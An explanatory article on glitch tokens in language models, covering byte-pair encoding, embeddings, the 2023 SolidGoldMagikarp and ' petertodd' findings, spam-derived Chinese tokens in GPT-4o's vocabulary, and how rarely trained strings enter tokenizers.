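# Glitch tokens and under-trained vocabulary entries in reused tokenizers

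## Tokenizers, vocabularies and embeddings

Glitch tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that can make the model behave abnormally, for example by repeating the wrong word, inventing content or producing garbage. A model takes in text as a sequence of numbers, which a separate program called the tokenizer produces. Each number stands for one string in a fixed list. The strings are tokens and the list is the vocabulary, which in current models has between 32,000 and about 260,000 entries. Most entries are common words, parts of words or punctuation. Some are strings that hardly ever occurred in the model's training text, and these can become glitch tokens. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space at the front is part of the token).

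Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, gave commercial models a short Python list and asked them to rewrite it with one element per line, copying every element exactly, however strange it looked. The elements included "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative", each of which is a single token in the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the elements. Sometimes the model wrote a different string and then failed to tell it apart from the original, and sometimes its output degenerated into repetition. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of glitch tokens in the newer models GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

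Developers first build the tokenizer by running a counting algorithm over a sample of text. They then fix the vocabulary and train the model, a neural network, on text that the tokenizer has converted to numbers. Land and Bartolo point out that the tokenizer's sample is usually smaller than the model's training text and should ideally resemble it. Nothing in the procedure ensures that it does, so a string can be frequent enough in the sample to get a token but scarcely appear in the training text. Developers can also reuse a vocabulary that someone else built from their own sample.

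### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and handled words outside the list poorly. A vocabulary of word pieces avoids this problem because a rare word can always be split into several pieces.

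The algorithm starts with single characters as its symbols. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever that pair occurs, and counts again. Each joining step is called a merge, and the tokenizer stores it as a merge rule. The final vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one entry per merge, so the developer sets its size by choosing how many merges to run.

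In a sample text, "cat" occurs 6 times, "hat" 5 times, "hats" 4 times and "bits" 3 times. (Sennrich and colleagues also put a marker at the end of each word, which this example leaves out.) The most frequent adjacent pair is "a" with "t", which occurs 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 times across "cat", "hat" and "hats". The next most frequent are "h" with "a" at 9 and "t" with "s" at 7. "a" and "t" are therefore merged first, into "at". The count for "t" with "s" then drops from 7 to 3, because only "bits" still has a separate "t".

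| Merge | Pair | Count | The sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 15 | c·at (6), h·at (5), h·at·s (4), b·i·t·s (3) |
| 2 | h + at | 9 | c·at (6), hat (5), hat·s (4), b·i·t·s (3) |
| 3 | c + at | 6 | cat (6), hat (5), hat·s (4), b·i·t·s (3) |
| 4 | hat + s | 4 | cat (6), hat (5), hats (4), b·i·t·s (3) |

Seven characters and four merges give a vocabulary of eleven tokens. One of them, "at", was the most frequent pair but no longer occurs as a separate token in the sample, because later merges absorbed all fifteen occurrences. It is an intermediate fragment, a token made on the way to longer ones. Sennrich and colleagues had already noted this effect in a footnote, with the example "safeguar", which appeared in their training text only as part of "safeguard".

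To encode new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them. For "bats", rule 1 turns b·a·t·s into b·at·s and no other rule applies, so the result is three tokens, including the fragment "at". For "chats", rule 1 turns c·h·a·t·s into c·h·at·s, and rule 2 turns that into c·hat·s. Rule 3 doesn't apply because no "c" comes directly before "at". Rule 4 then gives c·hats, so the model receives two tokens, "c" and "hats". The sequence "c", "hat", "s" would decode to the same five letters, but the tokenizer never produces it for this word because the rules give only one result for each input.

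### Pre-tokenization, spaces and bytes

Real tokenizers cut text into short chunks before any merging begins, a step called pre-tokenization. Merges cannot cross the boundary between two chunks. One reason for the split is to avoid using vocabulary entries on near-duplicates. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, found that plain BPE created separate entries for variants of one common word, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore barred merges between different categories of character, with an exception for spaces. The split also speeds up the algorithm because, as *Faster Superword Tokenization* explains, it can count how often each distinct chunk occurs and work from those counts without going back to the running text, as in the toy example with four words.

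Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, publishes code for a GPT-2-style tokenizer that uses a pattern to split text into chunks. The pattern matches runs of letters, runs of digits and runs of other symbols, each with at most one space in front, and separates English endings such as "'ve". For example, it splits "I've 2 hats!" into "I", "'ve", " 2", " hats" and "!".

The space is thus attached to the word that follows it. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), a guide to a widely used software library, shows "Hello world" turning into the token numbers 9906 and 1917, where 1917 stands for " world" with its space. The string "world" without the space is a separate entry with its own number, and the model has to learn from examples that the two are related. A string can therefore be one token in the middle of a sentence and several at the start of a line. Anyone testing for glitch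 tokens has to allow for this. Land and Bartolo saw models drop a leading space after a quotation mark even with normal tokens, so they sometimes put a short label before the test string to separate the space from the quotation mark.

Splitting rules differ between tokenizers. OpenAI's cl100k, which has about 100,000 tokens and is used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, lets many punctuation characters take the place of the leading space, so "$PostalCodesNL" could become a single token.

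If the smallest units are characters, a character missing from the sample has no token. Covering all of Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, would have taken more than 130,000 starting symbols at the time of GPT-2. Radford and colleagues started from bytes instead. UTF-8, a common text encoding, represents unaccented English letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation marks with one byte each and any other character with two to four ("é" takes two). A byte has only 256 possible values, so 256 starting tokens can encode any string. Nearly all of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary entries therefore came from merges. The conversion also loses no information, since BPE is reversible according to OpenAI's documentation for its tokenizer library, tiktoken.

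In a byte-level tokenizer, a merge can join bytes that make up only part of a character, and the resulting token does not correspond to any readable text by itself. Also, 13 of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a tokenizer that includes all 256 has 13 tokens that properly encoded text can never produce. Land and Bartolo found that such bytes are a common source of untrained tokens across models.

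### Input and output embeddings

A token's number is only a label, so token 1917 has no more in common with token 1918 than with token 40,000. The model first replaces each number with the token's input embedding, a vector (list) of *d* numbers learned during training. It looks up this vector in a table with *d* columns and one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 model had *V* = 50,257 and *d* = 768, so its table held about 38.6 million numbers.

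At the other end the model has to say which token comes next. Its layers turn the text so far into one final vector *h*. Each token *i* also has an output embedding *uᵢ*, again a vector of length *d*, and multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score, *sᵢ* = *h* · *uᵢ*. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

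Suppose the whole vocabulary is "hat", "cat", "hats" and "at", with scores of 3, 2, 0 and −5. The exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39, 1 and 0.007, which sum to 28.48. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% and 0.02%. The model will practically never write a token with a strongly negative score, whatever the user asks for.

The sum in the denominator runs over the entire vocabulary, so every prediction uses a token's output embedding, even if the token never appears in the training text. Such a token is always a wrong answer, and its input embedding is never looked up.

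Some models use tied embeddings, meaning that one table supplies both the input and output embedding of each token. Press and Wolf made an early case for tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), where it improved the predictions of several models. Tying also saves space, and small models have the most to gain. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that two separate tables make up over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of research models, and still about 9% at 2.8 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 models tie their embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion upwards. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 among those that do not.

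Tied embeddings resemble output embeddings more than input embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one with tied and one with separate embeddings. They fitted a linear map between the embedding tables, then measured how closely each token's vectors aligned, with 1 meaning the same direction. The tied vectors scored 0.719 against the other run's output embeddings and 0.525 against its input embeddings. The two runs used different versions of the training data, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. When a tied model reads a rare token, it therefore uses a vector shaped in large part by training steps where that token was a wrong answer.

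### Under-trained, untrained, glitch and unreachable tokens

An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that was rare or absent in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo use "untrained" only when they have clear evidence that a token was completely absent. Both terms apply to a token in a particular model, so the same entry can be under-trained in one model and ordinary in another that uses the same tokenizer. Developers rarely publish token counts for their training text, so researchers mostly have to use the model's weights to infer which tokens are under-trained.

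A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model behave abnormally. Because this definition is based on behaviour, the number of glitch tokens depends heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo used prompts designed to make a model repeat a token, and counted a failure if the model gave that token a probability below 1% on every prompt. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 128,256 vocabulary entries failed. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length in characters. By that standard, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same vocabulary size, has 22,026 glitch tokens (17.17%), and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 (11.86%).

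The counts of 556 and 22,026 differ about fortyfold, although the models are closely related. The tasks and the pass mark must explain most of the difference. Land and Bartolo tested only the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, but this can hardly explain the gap, since their count for an OLMo model rose only from 175 to 191 when they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens. A model may use a common word correctly in every sentence and still miscount its letters, so the wider definition very probably includes many tokens that the model saw often in training.

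Some of the failures it catches do matter to users. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome", a glitch token, describes a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", which uses ordinary tokens, the model correctly describes a library of icons.

Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens overlap because a model has little chance to learn anything useful about a string it hardly saw in training. The two groups are not identical, as AI21's model Jamba shows. Its start-of-text marker clearly occurred in training, but only as input, and the model gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁸ when it should output it. The marker therefore fails the repetition test despite being well trained. Conversely, Land and Bartolo tested the 1,280 Jamba tokens that looked least trained, and all but 6 passed.

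The test itself adds further mismatches. A model that strongly favours English may translate a foreign word instead of copying it, which looks like a glitch but is weak evidence of how often the word appeared in training. Some under-trained tokens also pass the 1% threshold in a prompt full of repetitions but still cause errors in ordinary use.

An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer never produces from any text. The test is to decode the token to its string, encode that string, and see whether the same token ID comes back. Pre-tokenization can make a token unreachable. Stability AI slightly modified cl100k for its StableLM2 models, adding a rule that splits numbers into digits. Merges cannot cross a split, so the tokenizer can no longer produce the old tokens for multi-digit numbers. An unreachable token is normally untrained too, because the same tokenizer prepares the training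 text, but a later change in the tokenizer software can make a trained token unreachable. In OLMo, Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, many of which had occurred in training. They traced this in part to an incompatible change between versions of the tokenizer library.

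## SolidGoldMagikarp and the first tokens that broke models

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across " SolidGoldMagikarp" in January 2023 while working on a different problem at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They published the discovery on the forum LessWrong on 5 February. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) listed over a hundred tokens that OpenAI's models failed to repeat, often producing bizarre output instead. Rumbelow and Watkins called these tokens "weird", "forbidden" or "unspeakable", but people online soon settled on "glitch tokens".

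### Prompt generation and the tokens near the centroid

The original project was a method for generating prompts automatically. Given a target token such as " girl", it searches for the input that makes a model most likely to write that token next. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, in which researchers start with a random picture and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the classifier's score for a label such as "goldfish". The final picture shows what the network has learned to associate with goldfish.

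Tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "hat". Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted the input embeddings. At each step they calculated which small change to these vectors would make the target more probable, and made that change. Most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token, so they kept the vectors close to real embeddings.

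This can work only if tokens with related meanings have nearby embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins found evidence that they do using k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of random centres, assigns each token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until little changes. Many clusters were much the same across different random starts.

To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token closest to its centroid, the average of its embeddings. They expected a typical member, but the same few strings kept turning up for different clusters, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens were rarely members of the clusters whose centroids they were nearest to. Averaging many vectors that point in different directions gives a point near the middle of all the embeddings, so a token in the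 middle can be the closest one to many centroids.

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had unusually short vectors. They then checked how far the tokens were from the centroid of the entire vocabulary. In GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest token, at a distance of 0.063, compared with 1.003 for the average token.

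Strange tokens were not close to the centroid in every model. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, they tended to be as far from the centroid as possible, and the closest tokens were common ones such as " It" and " That". In GPT2-small, many strange tokens were close, but "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy" were among the farthest. Even in GPT-J, closeness is a poor definition of strangeness. Watkins (2023) reported in *Mapping the semantic void* that about 1,000 tokens were well inside the shell that holds most of the vocabulary, several times the number on the list of strange ones.

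Before the post appeared, Twitter and LessWrong users had already noticed that ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins credit a researcher who writes as janus with observing that GPT-3's instruction-following versions were "particularly deranged" in this respect. The same researcher had also seen that different models gave different substitutes for the string, which can help to identify a model. Rumbelow and Watkins added a search of the whole vocabulary and a large record of failures.

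### Asking models to repeat the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings online, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave baffling answers. They then moved most of their tests to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, because ChatGPT had no adjustable settings and was changing daily. They set the temperature to 0. Temperature divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. At 0 the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

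They used twelve templates, all small variations on "Please can you repeat back the string '<token>' to me?" Even a change in word order, or from single to double quotation marks, could produce a completely different answer. The first round covered 73 tokens and a later one 133, with many thousands of outputs. The examples below are all from davinci-instruct-beta.

| Kind of failure | Token in the prompt | Output |
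|---|---|---|
| Evasion | various | "I can't hear you."; "You are not authorized to access this information." |
| A different word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| A different glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Spelling out something else | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
| Invented pronunciation | " externalToEVA" | "The string 'senal' is pronounced 'en-sir-ee-uhn'." |
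| Varying output at temperature 0 | " guiActiveUn" | "You are not a robot."; "You are a banana." |

The two answers to " guiActiveUn" came up about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed, but did not test, that the strange tokens left several continuations with almost equal scores, so that tiny rounding errors decided which one was highest. "Evasion" is their label for a kind of output, not evidence of a motive. A model that gets no usable information from a token must still continue the text, and "I can't hear you" is a natural reply to a request to repeat something inaudible.

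ChatGPT mostly stalled when it reached one of the tokens, but it replaced some of them with the same text over many attempts. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". It repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers" at first and as "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark.

Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of davinci-instruct-beta's completions contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the models could repeat without trouble. When asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", for example, davinci-instruct-beta wrote a short dialogue about whether somebody had said " newcom". GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show this pattern.

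To find every such token, Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. They discarded the tokens that the model repeated, ignoring differences such as capital letters, which left a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy these in lists of 50, which cut the number to 374. They judged 133 of them "truly weird" (0.26% of the vocabulary) and 241 "merely confused". The second group is mostly word endings, which ChatGPT had difficulty producing without the rest of the word. For example, it repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty".

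The boundary between the groups is imprecise. Rumbelow and Watkins extended the weird list to 141 tokens after publication, and " Leilan" and "aterasu" appear on both lists. The search probably missed some tokens, since it kept only those that failed with both models.

Two checks support the idea that the failures come from particular tokens and not from odd-looking text in general. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* reported that ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but turned "TheNitromeFan" into "182". ChatGPT made the same error without the leading space, even though removing the space changes how the tokenizer splits the string. "Nitrome" is itself on the weird list, so the model probably still received a glitch token. Watkins told Vice that an earlier GPT-3 model could likewise repeat "streamer dot" but not "StreamerBot".

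The other check used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had not been trained to follow instructions. These models almost never repeated a string when simply asked to, so failures proved little. Rumbelow and Watkins instead wrote a prompt with three strings, each followed by an exact copy, and then the test string. They tried 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

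| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

This is the best controlled of Rumbelow and Watkins's experiments. All three models (GPT2-small, GPT2-xl and GPT-J) copied strings they had almost certainly never seen, because the tokenizer breaks nonsense into short, familiar pieces. Each did far worse on single tokens from the list, though GPT2-xl did much better than GPT-J, a larger model. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that tokens closer to the centroid are harder to repeat. The three results fit this explanation, but three models are too few to establish it. A commenter pointed out that GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, while the GPT-2 models tie theirs. This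 difference cannot fully explain the results, because GPT2-small also has tied embeddings and did as badly as GPT-J.

### The " petertodd" outputs

The most discussed token on the list is " petertodd". Watkins and Rumbelow (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced it with near certainty to the online handle of a Bitcoin developer, partly because outputs for the token often mention cryptocurrency. In January Watkins had given davinci-instruct-beta a modified version of one of his templates, "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me immediately!" The model spelled out, in capital letters joined by hyphens, "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" About half the time it produced a long run of the letter N instead.

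The sentence, which some readers found sinister, was one striking result among thousands of completions. Watkins (2023) reports in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* that the same wording produced nothing noteworthy for any other glitch token. Watkins ran the prompt again in late 2023 and instead got "nothing is faire now that is", spelled out the same way over and over (*′ petertodd’’s last stand*, 2024). The model had evidently changed slightly. The old ending was still among the likely continuations, but a small shift in the scores was enough to replace it.

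Other observations rest on larger samples, typically 250 outputs per prompt, which Watkins published. When he asked davinci-instruct-beta "So what's the deal with ' petertodd'?" at temperature 0.7, it commonly answered as though the question had been about "tyrant", "antagonist" or "neoliberalism". Its poems about " petertodd" were mostly bleak, but some were cheerful and some were about cryptocurrency. The base davinci model, which had no instruction training, rarely wrote a poem.

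A third model, text-davinci-003, usually wrote about other subjects when prompted for a poem about " petertodd". Watkins gave it the opening of a chat in which a friendly assistant has agreed to write the poem, and ran this 2,000 times at temperature 0.7. Of the poems, 1,042 (52%) mentioned " Leilan", 488 mentioned " Pyrrha", 485 mentioned " Skydragon" and 168 mentioned " Tsukuyomi". Only 12 mentioned " petertodd" (0.6%, though Watkins printed 6%).

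Watkins tested the substitution more widely before OpenAI withdrew the model. He combined 96 ways of phrasing the request with 48 kinds of text, from haiku to obituary, and recorded the five highest-scoring candidates for the next name in each of the 4,608 prompts. " Skydragon" averaged 0.22, " Leilan" 0.217 and " Pyrrha" 0.11. These figures overstate the true probabilities because he applied softmax to the five candidates alone, but the ranking roughly agrees with the poem counts. When he informally asked for poems about made-up names, the model wrote about the name he had given.

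The substitution was therefore repeatable while the model existed. Watkins went much further, proposing that GPT-3 had learned two archetypes from its training text, a "Shadow/Trickster" figure and a "Great Mother Goddess", and that the embeddings of " petertodd" and " Leilan" happened to point towards them. He called the hypothesis "admittedly vague". OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings, so nobody outside the company could look for the two directions.

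Simpler explanations account for some of the evidence. " Leilan", " Skydragon" and " Tsukuyomi" are characters in Puzzle & Dragons, a mobile game about dragons and gods, so mythological poems are unsurprising once the model has made the substitution. The hostile tone of " petertodd" might come from a few training examples of online arguments about Bitcoin, although no one tested this. Neither explanation shows why a developer's handle would lead the model to characters from a game.

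The wording of a prompt can also make the answer dramatic. A LessWrong reader gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives, and asked for a translation. One answer began "I am a powerful being". When the reader removed the tokens and left the rest of the prompt, the answer was "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The question therefore contributed at least as much to the grandiose tone in that experiment as the tokens did. This is a single comparison with one kind of prompt, so it does not explain away the " petertodd" results, but many of those also came from requests for poems and folktales.

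### The change of 14 February 2023

ChatGPT stopped failing on the listed tokens around 14 February 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, while GPT-3 models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing models, still malfunctioned. OpenAI did not explain the change and had not answered Vice's request for comment.

Watkins came to doubt that it was a deliberate fix. In 2024 he argued that OpenAI had probably replaced the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT with one that used the cl100k vocabulary. Most of the old strings are not single tokens in cl100k, so they are split into several ordinary ones. He had earlier suggested that ChatGPT now received " petertodd" as " pet", "erto" and "dd". The replacement is inferred from the models' behaviour, but it would explain why so many unrelated failures ended at once and why the davinci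 models, which kept the old vocabulary, continued to fail.

GPT-4's new vocabulary still includes " davidjl", a token on the 2023 list. The software developer Simon Willison described GPT-4 reading it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

Even the davinci models' responses changed over time. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta answered a request to repeat "?????-?????-" with an obscene insult every time. By the end of the year, Watkins got the insult in only about 3% of attempts and a correct copy in the rest. He concluded that he had been wrong to think the model incapable of repeating the token.

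OpenAI withdrew all its GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, including davinci, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, and the ChatGPT version that wrote "distribute" is also gone. The insults and the " petertodd" poems now exist only in published outputs, screen recordings and videos. GPT-2 and GPT-J can still be queried because anyone can download their weights. Gibson (2025) ran experiments on GPT2-small in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, and McCormick (2025) still found " SolidGoldMagikarp" among the tokens that GPT-2 is most strongly biased against writing. Researchers can therefore still check the repetition test with 85 tokens, but mostly not Watkins's broader claims about GPT-3, since he thinks GPT-2 and GPT-J are too small to show those effects reliably.

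### The explanation offered at the time

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a "possible, partial explanation". OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text, and many of the glitch tokens looked like they came from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. The models were trained on more carefully selected text, which may have left out such sources. If so, the model had hardly ever seen these tokens and, in their words, "doesn't know what to do" with them.

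They had no access to GPT-3's training text or weights, so they could not count how often any token had occurred. The outputs suggest that some of the tokens were rare rather than absent. The LessWrong reader who tried the coded-language prompt had also asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each glitch token. For " gmaxwell", the handle of another Bitcoin developer, it correctly listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", so it had learned something about that handle. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it listed "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate", so it treated the token as a synonym of "distribute" even when it did not have to copy it.

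Scarcity in training explains why a model would handle a token badly, but not why " SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute" rather than some other word, or why " newcom" turned up so often. Rumbelow told Vice that this explanation "doesn't really fully explain the extent of the weirdness". Rumbelow and Watkins also admitted that they had no good argument for why the embeddings of rare tokens should gather near the centroid, and the reverse pattern in GPT2-xl made the question harder. They suggested that the embeddings might have stayed close to their random starting values, which could differ between models. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp*, a LessWrong post of 14 February 2023, offered a geometric reason why a model might be unable to write some of the tokens, but it did not cover all of them or explain why training had produced such embeddings.

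## How unused strings get into a vocabulary

At each step, BPE merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in the tokenizer's training text. A string can therefore get an entry because one website repeats it thousands of times, or because it is an intermediate step in building a longer one. Developers also add some entries by hand. In all these cases, the token may rarely appear in the model's training data.

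### Usernames, shop software and game logs

" SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan", "Adinida" and "Smartstocks" are usernames of people who posted in r/counting, a Reddit forum where members post ever larger whole numbers. The forum ranked its most active members, so these names occurred very often in one small part of the web. A fifth member's username, davidjl123, became the token " davidjl" because GPT-2's splitting rule separates letters from digits.

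Another group of strings comes from text that programs print in bulk but hardly anyone types. "isSpecialOrderable", "quickShipAvailable" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are names of data fields in the code of online shop pages, which can repeat each name for every item on sale. "ForgeModLoader" and "MpServer" come from logs of the game Minecraft, and ten tokens, including "srfN" and "sqor", come from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program.

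Three GPT-2 tokens, サーティワン ("thirty-one") and two pieces of it, come from a promotion in Puzzle & Dragons, the mobile game behind " Leilan". The game once ran a Japan-only event with the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins, which advertises 31 flavours, and put サーティワン in front of seven names.

The origins of some strings are uncertain. "largeDownload" probably comes from journal websites where the links "View large" and "Download slide" run together without a space. Nobody has found a source for "?????-?????-".

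These origins explain why the strings were frequent in the tokenizer's sample. It is harder to establish that they were rare in the model's training text, because OpenAI has published neither the sample nor the training text. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, list WebText as the sample for GPT-2's tokenizer. OpenAI also used WebText, a collection of web pages, to train GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the mismatch between sample and training text may have been small for GPT-2. Land and Bartolo did not find " SolidGoldMagikarp" among the confirmed under-trained tokens of GPT-2, but they did find it among those of GPT-J and Phi-2, which use the same vocabulary but were trained on different text.

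By contrast, GPT-NeoX 20B's developers built its tokenizer from The Pile, the public dataset on which they also trained the model. Only 10 of the 993 tokens that looked least trained failed Land and Bartolo's repetition test.

### Chinese advertising phrases in o200k

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new tokenizer, o200k, which handles non-English languages more efficiently. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, extracted its 100 longest Chinese tokens. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) reported that only three of them were everyday expressions. The rest came from gambling or pornography, and the longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch". In the older cl100k, the longest Chinese tokens are ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

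In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had twelve native speakers label o200k's Chinese tokens with the help of Google searches. Of the 3,920 tokens with at least two Chinese characters, they classed 912 (23%) as polluted.

| Category | Tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 522 | 天天中彩票 ("everyday lottery") |
| Adult content | 277 | 青青草 ("green grass", the name of a pornographic app) |
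| Online video | 51 | 在线观看 ("watch online") |
| Anomalous | 46 | 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the master") |
| Unofficial online games | 16 | 传奇私服 ("Legend private server") |

Among tokens with three or more characters, 773 (46.6%) are polluted. The definition is broad and includes "watch online", a harmless phrase in itself. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic classifier for other vocabularies, and it also flagged "sex life" and the name of the popular game Honor of Kings. Even so, it found only 48 polluted tokens of this length in Alibaba's Qwen vocabulary, 17 in DeepSeek's, and none in cl100k.

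The phrases are frequent because spammers insert them into unrelated websites, where search engines will index them. Google had indexed a search page on the US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site. MIT Technology Review found that site's name in at least five o200k tokens. In mC4, a public collection of web text, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page where 大发快三, the name of a lottery game, appeared 67 times above and below a normal article.

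Spam does not dominate the longest tokens in every language. Deedy Das, an investor who had worked on Google Search, looked at the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens and found words from the news, such as "Prime Minister". He suspected that websites in those languages attract fewer spammers.

There are two accounts of why GPT-4o handles the Chinese phrases badly. Land told MIT Technology Review that developers usually build the tokenizer early and then keep cleaning the model's training text for months, so spam can shape the vocabulary and then be filtered out. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the model was trained on the spam during pre-training, the long first stage that uses web text, but not in the later stages. They point out that GPT models given one advertising token tend to answer with others. A model could hardly have learned that association without training on the phrases.

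Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's filter removed most but not all of the spam. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o correctly repeated 54.2% of the polluted tokens and 96.0% of the normal ones, which is consistent with the model having seen many of the phrases only a few times. OpenAI has not published the data that would settle the question, and its later models use the same vocabulary.

### Repetition inside a single document

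BPE counts occurrences across the whole sample, regardless of how many documents they come from. A string that appears 5,000 times in one file therefore ranks above a word that appears once in each of 4,000 files. The BigCode project published the text it used to build the tokenizer for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, so outsiders can check this. Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens to single files.

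One of the files shows how long a variable name can be in Java by repeating a 64-letter string of placeholder text that begins "Loremipum" and ends "velvelittr". The string has no spaces or punctuation where pre-tokenization could split it, so BPE kept joining the pieces. One resulting token starts with "ittr", the end of one copy, and continues into the next copy as far as "velvel", so it exists only because the file puts the copies side by side.

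Another file contains text in base-64, a way of writing binary data with 64 ordinary characters. Tokens such as "BjKPZFq" come from it. There are about 4.4 trillion possible seven-character base-64 strings, so this one is very unlikely to have become frequent by chance. The file must have contained the same data many times.

The third file lists solutions by dialect for a version of the word game Wordle. It produced the token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for the German of eastern Switzerland, presumably because that label appears beside many of the words.

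GPT-2's vocabulary has a similar case on a larger scale. It has tokens for "ÃÂ" repeated to lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters, a pattern typical of text decoded with the wrong encoding. The lengths double because, once BPE has joined "Ã" and "Â", each pair in a long run is next to an identical pair, so the next merge joins two pairs into four characters, and so on. In OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, all 9,468 occurrences of the longest token come from archive.org, where a single page contains about 200,000 characters of the pattern.

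### Intermediate fragments

BPE also creates rarely used tokens from ordinary text. In the toy sample of "cat", "hat", "hats" and "bits", the fragment "at" never appears on its own after the later merges. It stays in the vocabulary because the tokenizer needs it to build "hat" and "cat", but a model trained on this sample would never receive it as a token.

GPT-2's token numbers follow the order of the merges, so they show how an unused string can get into the vocabulary. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. Right after BPE created the shorter string, the most frequent pair left in the sample was that string followed by "Fan". Nearly every " TheNitrome" must therefore have been part of the full username, and the next merge absorbed those occurrences.

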